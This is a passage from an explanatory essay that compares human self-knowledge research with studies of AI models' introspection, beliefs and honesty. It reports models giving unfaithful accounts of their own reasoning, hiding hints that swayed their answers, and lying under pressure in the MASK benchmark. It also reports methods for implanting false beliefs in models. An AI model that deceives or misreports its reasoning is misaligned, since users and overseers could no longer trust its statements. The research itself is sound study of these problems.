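In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a series of experiments on how well people know what influences them. In one, interviewers in a shop laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers suggested that position had influenced them, nearly everyone denied it.

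In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions such as naming a detergent. The pairs raised the share of intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or their mothers used it.

People also blamed things that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. On average, the students who heard the saw rated the film no lower than those who didn't.

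Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by applying a theory about what usually causes such judgements. This feels like looking inward, but they don't observe the actual causes. If so, an outsider with the same theory should identify the causes just as well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job application in which five details varied, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant, then said how each detail had affected them. Other people, who hadn't read the application, guessed how such details would affect their own judgement.

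Both groups' answers about the applicant's intelligence matched the real effects almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98. The readers' reports about how much they liked her had a correlation of −0.31 with the real effects, which is worse than chance, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct account of one's reasons is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

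Critics objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job application experiment found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson had also looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. They agreed that people are often right, as when someone says he dislikes a stranger because the stranger hit him.

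### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking experiment compares groups, so it can't show that any particular shopper was mistaken. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect individual mistakes. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

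Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including everyone who later claimed to have noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. How similar the two faces looked made no overall difference to detection. Independent raters found the reasons for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had, which would be like praising a woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn, so some trace of the real choice survived.

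Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants were just too polite to complain. The effect extends beyond faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes the same trick with jam and tea, in which people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

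The most extreme cases come from patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Each half then sees the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and usually only the left half can speak. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, so the speaking half of his brain saw only the claw. When they asked him to point to matching pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

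The speaking half of the patient's brain had no information about the snow, yet the explanation came as readily as a true one would have. His case shows that someone can lack all information about a cause without noticing that anything is missing, though one patient with an unusual brain tells us little about how often this happens in healthy people.

### Carrying the one

Interpretability researchers can sometimes compare a model's account of its reasoning with the computation itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum, another works out that the last digit is 5, and the two combine to give 95. If a user asks Claude how it got the answer, however, it describes the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the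 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing the arithmetic. If so, its account would be a theory about how people add, much like the shoppers' theories about why people like stockings, whereas a schoolchild who gives the same account may well be telling the truth.

Anthropic's researchers also gave Claude a harder problem, the cosine of a large number. Claude claimed to have done the calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they suggested an answer, Claude worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. For the square root of 0.64, the steps Claude wrote down did match its internal computation. The researchers' method captures only a fraction of the computation, so it could have missed a calculation in the cosine problem. That limitation is less likely to explain the backwards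 reasoning, because changing the suggested answer changed the steps.

### Hints that change the answer

When a model writes its reasoning before it answers, researchers call that reasoning faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. To test this, they add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

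*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions with six types of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the least faithful model acknowledged it 39.7% of the time and the most faithful 89.9%. Yanda Chen and colleagues, who devised the hints, had earlier reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates depend partly on how responses are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

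In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. The answers may also omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning, which would be less sinister. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

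Models can also give unfaithful explanations when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answer yes to both of two opposite questions, or no to both, and give a different argument each time. In one example, the order in which the question named two locations seemed to affect the answer, but the model never mentioned it, just as no shopper mentioned the position of the stockings. Models that reason at length were more faithful, but not perfectly so.

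The closest human experiment dates from 1931, when the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both at once, and asked people to tie them together. Once they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when he pressed them. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one, and they all credited that instead.

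On these figures, most of Young's models acknowledged their hints more often than Maier's participants did. The comparison isn't fair, because a swinging cord is easier to overlook than a sentence that gives the answer, and a person would probably remember copying an answer from a neighbour. The models also write their reasoning before they answer, so the text can be part of how they reach the answer, whereas Maier's participants had to explain theirs afterwards, from memory.

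### Planted thoughts

A model could mention a hint by rereading the question. To find out whether models can report anything about their internal activity, researchers have to change that activity without changing the text. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activity when someone asked about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

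At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named it in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials where Lindsey planted nothing, it never claimed to notice a thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before it used the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own text. Planting the patterns also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, with "ocean" planted, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

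*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports similar experiments on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. At one setting, the model detected 10.8% of planted thoughts and correctly named 4.6%, again with no false alarms. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not one had been planted. The ability therefore came from later training, in which models learn from pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers removed the internal pattern that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8% and correct naming to 24.1%, while false alarms rose to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn during training to deny having thoughts.

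Detecting a thought and naming it seem to depend on largely separate mechanisms. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes two other open models that raised no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials but often named the wrong thing, often apples. They apparently detected that something was unusual and then guessed what it was.

Lindsey also ran an experiment that resembles choice blindness. He forced a model to reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model typically said it was an accident. But when he planted the idea of bread in the model's internal activity before the reply, the model was more likely to claim the word as its own, and it invented a reason for thinking of bread.

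Johansson and colleagues changed which face people appeared to have chosen without altering their memory of choosing, and most people didn't notice. When Lindsey changed only the word a model appeared to have said, the models usually did notice, though an irrelevant word is easier to spot than an unfamiliar face. The model accepted the word as its own only after Lindsey also altered its record of what it was about to say. This suggests that the model consults such a record, since altering it would otherwise have had no effect.

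### What each speaker has to go on

In both people and AI models, the explanation often comes from a part of the system that lacks the relevant information. P.S. is the clearest human case. The shoppers could see the order of the stockings but couldn't perceive how it affected them. Claude uses two ways of adding to reach the answer, but they apparently don't inform its later description of the method. The planted thoughts show that some information gets through, but only sometimes.

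When people or models lack access to their own reasons, they may offer a plausible theory instead. People's theories come largely from their culture and are at least about people. A model learns its theories from human writing, so they may describe how people think rather than how the model works, as when a model says it carried the 1 but added the numbers another way. This puts models at a disadvantage, although better information about how they work could reduce it.

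Neither the shoppers nor the models notice the mistake, so someone else has to expose it. This is easier with models, because a researcher can ask a model the same question with and without a hint, and the model won't remember the first attempt. Researchers can't do that with a shopper, or trace her choice through her brain as Anthropic traced the sum through the model.

Under Nisbett and Wilson's rule, speakers show self-knowledge when they describe their own thinking more accurately than an outsider could. The models that detected planted thoughts meet this standard, because an outsider who saw only the conversation could not have known which trials contained one. They succeeded in only a minority of trials, in an artificial setting, and Lindsey warns that the mechanism may be shallow. Still, models seem to differ from people only in degree in how well they know the causes of their own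 answers.

### Experiences and intentions

One could object that these experiments ask people about the wrong thing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stockings, argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may know that one pair seemed softer to her without knowing that its position made it seem so. If she says "I chose it because it seemed softer", she may be right about her experience and wrong only about what caused it.

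Nisbett and Wilson largely accepted this. They thought people know more than any observer about their own sensations, plans and focus of attention, and doubted only that people can observe what causes their thoughts and actions. The experiments therefore test people's authority about themselves where it is weakest. They don't show that Anna is wrong when she says she is travelling to see her sister, and they don't refute Kant, who said that speakers are aware of what they believe, not of what caused them to believe it. The choice blindness experiments come closer to refuting him, because participants were wrong about which face they had chosen as well as why.

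Models may have something like intentions to report. Anthropic found that Claude picks a rhyme before it writes the line that leads up to it, so if Claude says "I was going to end with 'rabbit'", that could be true or false. It is harder to tell whether models have experiences to report. In one of Lindsey's trials, the model described a planted thought as "overly intense", and he had no way to check whether anything in the model corresponded to that description. If models have no experiences, Anna can truthfully say that the carriage felt cold and a model can't, however good its sensors are. Humans and models would then differ in kind in what they have to report, and no test of explanations could detect the difference.

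## Whether a model believes anything

Ben's true answer about the last train was insincere only because he believed it was false. If a model has no beliefs, it can be neither sincere nor a liar, because there is no belief for its words to match or contradict. At best it would resemble Carla, but unlike the model, she could have formed a belief by reading the timetable.

### What would count as a belief

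Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and three of their accounts matter here because they could give different verdicts on models.

The first view treats a belief as a pattern of dispositions. Anna counts as believing that the train leaves at 22:10 because she would say so if asked, would start running at 22:08 and would be surprised to see the train still there at 22:30. What goes on inside her head doesn't matter as long as the pattern holds.

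Decision theorists measure beliefs in this spirit, through choices. Suppose someone announces a probability x that it will rain tomorrow, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If the probability they really have in mind is p, they can expect to receive

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p + p² − (x − p)²

Only the last term depends on x, and it is zero when x = p, so people can expect to earn the most by reporting their actual confidence. Someone who is 70% sure can expect 79 cents by saying so, but only 70 cents by claiming to be certain.

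Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that bets don't work for measuring a model's beliefs, because a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They also thought that models did too little for anyone to infer beliefs from behaviour alone, but that objection is weaker now that models write programs and use tools.

On the second account, a belief is an internal representation that guides behaviour. Something in Anna's brain represents the train as leaving at 22:10, and she uses that representation to plan her evening. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking for such representations in models, mainly for practical reasons. Researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which they can't do with a brain.

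The American philosopher Donald Davidson set a higher standard for belief. He argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that beliefs can be mistaken, and that it gets this understanding by interpreting what others say about a world they share. He therefore denied that animals without language have beliefs. He also thought that beliefs come in systems, so that nobody could believe the last train has left without having other beliefs about trains or evenings.

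Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that models have no beliefs because they learn how language behaves rather than what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein think such arguments confuse what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured people for having children rather than for believing truths, but people still track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a network might predict text better if it kept track of which sentences were true. Experiments are needed to find out whether any network does this.

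### Four requirements

Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity in a model that seems to mark sentences as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for calling it belief-like:

1. **Accuracy.** The pattern marks sentences correctly on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer. It may fail on monetary policy, just as we would credit a foreign speaker with true beliefs about the chairs in the room before asking about economics.
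2. **Coherence.** If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false. Rewording a sentence doesn't change the verdict, and the pattern also covers combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
3. **Uniformity.** The same pattern works for cities, numbers and plants, so that researchers can read it on subjects where they don't already know what the model thinks.
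4. **Use.** The model relies on the pattern when it works out what to say.

No single requirement for belief is enough. Well-established facts are also things that most Westerners believe and anyone can check online, so a pattern in the model that matches them might be tracking popularity rather than truth. Coherence is easier to test because it doesn't require knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities a model assigns to "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. But coherence doesn't show that the pattern tracks truth either, since the sentences that are true in a well-written novel are also coherent.

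Use is the hardest to establish, because true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. Researchers can test it by changing a model's representations. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that a pattern can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser extent. If so, having beliefs is a matter of degree, and a model could have them to some extent. They designed the requirements for models, though, and people might not meet all of them. For example, a human brain might not mark truths about cities and truths about numbers in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this in models too, and say that a model that tracked the truth by a mix of methods would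 have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth.

### Reading "true" from a model's activity

The usual tool for finding such a pattern is a probe, a small program separate from the model. Researchers give the model many statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They record the list of numbers that represents each statement's last token at a chosen layer. This list has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The probe then learns a weight for each entry, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. Researchers call the set of weights a truth direction. They then test whether the probe can classify new statements from the numbers alone.

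Early probes did well until tests included sentences with the word "not". Herrmann and Levinstein describe one that was more than 80% accurate on common facts. When negated sentences were added, its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that how well a probe separates true statements from false ones depends on which layer of the network it reads. They measured how often a probe scored a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. From the fourth of Llama's 32 layers onward, a probe trained on simple statements about cities was almost perfect on similar statements. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", it scored close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, so it got nearly all of them backwards. A probe that only detected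 whether the city and the country belong together would make the same errors. By the middle layers, the probe handled both types of sentence.

This answers part of the sceptics' case. Quattrociocchi and colleagues inferred that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones, but for simple facts, something in the middle layers does. Truth directions appeared in later layers and were less reliable when the model had to work something out, such as counting the German cities in a list or checking a sum with several operations. Telling the model to judge whether the statements were correct also changed the directions.

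*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of truths, with probes trained on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and moral judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55, little better than chance, at detecting when a model changed its answer to please a user who claimed to be an expert. They also failed when the researchers told the model to play a dishonest person, so that true statements broke the instructions.

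Ying and colleagues treated the answer a model gave without pressure as its "true belief", much as the honesty test MASK does, and used it to decide when the model was trying to please. This is a simple form of the dispositional account. It is convenient, but it would also count a guess made without pressure as a belief.

A probe trained on all the situations together did well on all of them, so one general truth direction does exist. Ying and colleagues also tested whether models use these directions. Pushing a model's activity along a direction specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers relative to wrong ones, but pushing it along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The direction that best meets the requirement of uniformity therefore does badly on the requirement of use. A model may contain a general record of what is true that it doesn't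 use when it answers.

### Implanted facts

Researchers can also study belief by trying to give a model a new one and checking how far it spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F (about 230°C instead of 175°C). They had a model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that assumed the higher temperature, mixed them with as many ordinary web pages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

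To test whether the model had learned more than a sentence to repeat, Slocum and colleagues gave it tasks that went beyond questions about cakes. They asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Across 24 such false facts, models trained this way generally applied what they had learned, except for the most absurd claims. Editing the weights directly was much less successful, because it often changed one consequence of a fact and left the others as they were.

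The trained models also mostly kept to the implanted facts when challenged. The researchers told them that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and had a second model argue against them for four rounds. Some tried to persuade the other model that the implanted facts were true. Longer reasoning made hardly any difference. One model wrote that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on the implanted 450°F. When Slocum and colleagues only stated a false fact in the prompt, models used it in their work but often abandoned it when challenged.

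On the dispositional account, the model believes the claim about cakes much as a person might after learning to bake from a bad cookbook. If it then recommends 450°F, it makes Anna's kind of mistake, not Ben's. Probe results mostly supported this account, classifying the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. A stricter probe, trained to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge, still picked out most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues warn that a difference doesn't prove disbelief. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have learned to recognise that.

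The belief was less consistent when the claim was absurd. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the cube to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that made the same claim, it identified the claim as false.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for a way to make a model believe false facts without training a new model for each one. They trained one model on documents about thousands of invented facts, with the relevant fact in a marked field of the prompt, and then put new facts in that field. They counted a response as a success if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.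 The new beliefs were less resistant to challenge than beliefs from training on a single fact.

They also used a method that translates a model's activity partway through the network into the words it points towards. When the original model processed a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" kept appearing. In the trained model, these words appeared no more often than for true facts.

Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes. When the original model went along with a false fact, it nearly always said where the fact came from. Kant's clergyman likewise explained his church's teaching without vouching for it, so the original model was arguably more sincere than the trained one. The researchers then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised the success rate again. They acknowledge that this makes the measure harder to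 trust, because the model could have learned to omit the source without believing the fact.

### Answers that change with the conversation

A belief should also last for a while. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and used a probe to check which answer it represented as factual. After they told the model that today was "opposite day", it answered most science questions wrongly, as instructed, and the probe's readings flipped too. The probe had apparently learned to recognise the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

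So they trained a better probe, using opposite-day examples, to track the facts regardless of what the model was supposed to say. Then they replayed to Gemma a conversation it hadn't written, in which a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma answered 78% of the questions about these claims correctly before the conversation and none correctly afterwards. The better probe's readings also flipped, so Gemma represented the false answers as the factual ones. On general science questions, Gemma still got 95% right, down from 99%, and the probe's readings hardly changed.

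In another test, Gemma processed a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious. Its representations switched back and forth as it took each side. Stories had much less effect than conversations, even a story about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues tried only a few conversations. They also measured the model's activity after it had received an answer, so they can't say that the representations cause what it says.

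People's answers also depend on how questions are worded and ordered. Early pollsters found that more Americans would refuse to "allow" public speeches against democracy than would "forbid" them, although the two amount to the same thing. In a 1948 American survey experiment, people were much more willing to let communist reporters into the country if they had first been asked whether the Soviet Union should let in American ones. Many respondents probably had no settled opinion and formed one from whatever the questions brought to mind.

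People also hold a belief in one setting and not in another. A physics student may apply Newton's laws in an exam, yet assume in daily life that a moving object stops unless something keeps pushing it. A tourist may know that a glass walkway has passed every inspection and still expect it to give way. The model with the odd theory of gravity isn't so different, and if this kind of inconsistency ruled out having beliefs, many people would have none.

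Human parallels to Gemma's changes of side are harder to find. Someone who argues both sides at a debating club normally keeps the same view throughout and sets it aside while she speaks. It isn't clear that Gemma has a view of its own to set aside.

### Whose belief it is

It is hard to tell whether a model believes anything, partly because a network that has learned to continue any text can write the lines of many characters, such as a doctor, a swindler or a spiritual guru. Further training makes the helpful assistant its usual character. A belief might therefore belong to the network or only to the character, just as Iago's beliefs aren't those of the actor who plays him.

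Lampinen and colleagues favour the second reading, that the representations change to suit the role the model is playing while its underlying knowledge stays much the same. Some of their results support the comparison with an actor. Gemma still represented scientific facts correctly during the conversation about chakras, and a new conversation restores its usual answers because the weights haven't changed. But an actor playing Othello still knows that Desdemona is innocent, and the probe found no sign that Gemma still represented the facts correctly on the topic of the conversation itself. A better probe might find one, since Ying and colleagues showed that a probe can miss a truth direction that exists.

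Whether we call an answer sincere depends on whether we take the speaker to be the character or the network. Suppose that Gemma endorses a claim about chakras that it would reject in a new conversation. If the speaker is the character, it is saying what it currently represents as factual, so it is sincere but mistaken, like Anna. If the speaker is the network, it is performing, and the user may not realise this. The choice of speaker hardly matters for most factual questions, because the assistant character gives the answers that the network's knowledge supports. It matters a great deal when someone asks a model whether it is conscious, because the answer then depends on which character the model is playing.

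### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the British philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that nobody can sensibly assert a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though it could be true, since it often rains without our knowing. Anna could sensibly say of Ben that it is raining and he doesn't believe it, but Ben couldn't say this of himself. The usual explanation is that speakers present themselves as believing what they assert, and here the speaker goes on to deny that belief. Reading the sentence aloud from a page isn't odd, because the reader isn't asserting it.

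*Assertion and Belief* by Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models understand this. Eleven were open models with up to 36 billion weights, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They judged whether it made sense for someone to say, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." They also judged versions ending in the harmless "but that's okay" and the contradictory "but it isn't". Overall, they accepted Moore's type of sentence less often than the harmless one and more often than the contradiction, as people do. Rewording Moore's type of sentence generally didn't make the models accept it more often, so they weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

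In the read-aloud test, a teacher asks Robin to read out the sentence on her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and add a comment. Robin reads it and says she doesn't believe it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models accepted each sentence in the classroom than when Robin simply asserted it.

| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
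| The harmless sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The classroom made a large difference only to the sentence whose first half Robin was reading. So most of the models distinguished between asserting something and reading it aloud.

Zheng and colleagues then asked how the models reach these judgements. They described 12 situations and had each model rate how likely Robin was to say certain sentences in each. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and asked which situations Robin might be in. A listener who understands Robin by imagining what he would say in her place should give matching answers to both questions.

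Most models gave inconsistent answers about Moore's sentence. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for a claim but a feeling keeps her from believing it, like the tourist on the glass walkway. Most models predicted that she would deny the claim rather than say Moore's sentence. Yet when they were given Moore's sentence, they answered that she might well be in that situation. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first, occurring in 27% to 58% of the situations where the model had ruled the sentence out, depending on the model family.

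The models' written reasoning suggested a different method. The models named Moore's paradox in about half of 1,741 samples, and in about half they stated the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. They did not work out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs in any of the samples. In the walkway case, Claude Haiku brought up the rule every time and rejected the sentence because of it about half the time, although the situation makes the sentence reasonable. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

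The read-aloud result is solid, but the mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems. People often understand remarks they would never make themselves, so good listeners needn't assume that Robin talks as they do. The study didn't run the same comparison on people, so they might show the mismatch too. The models' written reasoning may also misdescribe what they did, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 did. Zheng and colleagues add that larger models could behave differently.

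The study also concerns Robin's beliefs, not the models' own. A small child can believe that it is raining without understanding Moore's paradox, and a program could apply the rule perfectly without believing anything. The results matter most on Davidson's account, because he required believers to grasp the difference between what is true and what someone thinks is true. The models show some grasp of this difference when they let Robin read her worksheet aloud. Whether they follow the rule themselves depends on whether their assertions express what they represent as true. The cake experiment is better evidence about that because the model's representations and advice changed together, although the training may have altered each separately.

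## Sincerity: lying and indifference to truth

Sincerity depends on how a speaker's words relate to what the speaker believes, and it can fail in at least three ways. For example, someone who believes that the last train leaves at 22:10 can still say that it leaves at 22:40. A model could do the same if it has beliefs or something close enough to them.

### Liars, palterers and bullshitters

Philosophers usually define lying as saying something one believes to be false, intending the listener to believe it. Ben lied about the last train in this sense, even though his answer happened to be true.

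Paltering is misleading people with true statements. Suppose Ben had told the stranger that people often catch a train from this station after eleven. If the late trains run only on Saturdays and today is Tuesday, the stranger will miss the last train even though Ben said nothing false. Kant allowed a sincere speaker to keep quiet, but Ben picks a true statement because it will lead the stranger to believe something that Ben doesn't.

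The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a third type in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. The philosopher Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who says that a town is wonderful because of its people. He doesn't know or care whether this is true, or even whether the audience believes it, as long as they think he is sincere.

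Carla's confident guess about the train was similar. It was correct, but bullshit needn't be false. The Language Log blog post *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's explanation that the bullshitter may not deceive us about the facts, or about what he takes them to be, but always tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". The stranger thinks Carla is passing on information, when she is only saying what sounds right.

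### How often people lie

Psychologists have mostly measured lying by asking people to report their own lies. For *Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), Bella DePaulo and colleagues had 77 American students and 70 other adults keep diaries for a week, noting every time they tried to mislead someone. The students recorded about two lies a day and the others about one. Most participants didn't consider their lies serious.

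Lying is much less evenly distributed than these averages might suggest. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and Franklin Boster surveyed 1,000 American adults. Sixty percent said they had told no lies in the previous 24 hours, while about 5% told nearly half of all the lies reported. Self-reports may be inaccurate because frequent liars may also lie to researchers, but the survey suggests that a typical person goes many days without lying.

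Economists measure lying without relying on self-reports by paying people to lie. In a common experiment, each participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, with higher numbers earning more money. The experimenter can't catch any individual liar but can estimate the amount of lying from the average report. Honest people will report 3.5 on average, while people who care only about money will all report a six.

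Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants, in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019). On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In the dice example, that would mean an average report of about 4.1. A desire to be honest and a desire to look honest together explained the results best. Someone who rolls a two and reports a five instead of a six may be trying to look honest.

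### The MASK test

To test a model's sincerity, researchers need to find out what it believes separately from what it says when a falsehood would be useful. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to do this with 1,500 examples. The test has four steps:

1. **Choose a fact that anyone can check.** One example is whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. (It was 11.4%.)
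2. **Ask about it neutrally.** The researchers ask the model three times in a plain setting, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
3. **Apply pressure.** They put the model in a situation where the truth would be inconvenient, such as writing a press statement for a client with something to hide. The prompt never tells the model outright to lie.
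4. **Compare the answers.** A second language model works out what each answer claims, and a simple program checks whether the claims match. A mismatch counts as a lie, while a vague reply counts as an evasion.

MASK scores accuracy separately, by comparing the neutral answers with the facts. It can therefore distinguish Anna from Ben, which an examiner with only their answers and a timetable couldn't do. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

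The table shows five of the models. The third column is whatever remains after the published shares of lies and honest answers.

| | Lied | Honest | Evaded, or had no belief | Lied at least once in ten attempts | Accurate when asked neutrally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 44.9% | 72.1% |
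| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 42.1% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 35.8% | 23.0% |

GPT-4o was nearly as accurate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but lied far more often, so accuracy does not ensure honesty under pressure. Llama 405B and Claude lied about equally often, but Claude gave more than twice as many honest answers. Llama mostly avoided lying by giving no definite answer, which Kant would have allowed.

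Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as the share of examples in which a model didn't lie. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B scores highest, but only because it seldom had a consistent belief to contradict. This complicates their finding that larger models are less honest. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The negative correlation weakened when they left out cases where a model had no belief, and it disappeared when they also counted a model as honest only if it didn't lie in ten attempts. It is safer to conclude that scale improved accuracy but not sincerity.

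Comparing these rates with the diaries doesn't show that models lie more than people. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke lies, and one of their criteria for keeping a prompt was that an AI responded to it deceptively. Nobody has given people the same test, and a junior press officer might also lie often on it.

The models also date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since replaced them. In August 2025, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5 was deceptive in 2.1% of its reasoned answers to typical ChatGPT traffic, down from 4.8% for the earlier o3. That rate is much lower than any in the table, mainly because ordinary users seldom give a model a reason to lie. The true rates could be higher, because OpenAI's method relied on reading the models' reasoning, which often omits what influenced an answer.

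### A lie, a role or a change of belief

A mismatch between the two answers doesn't prove that the model lied. It might have been playing a part, or the pressure might have changed what it believed.

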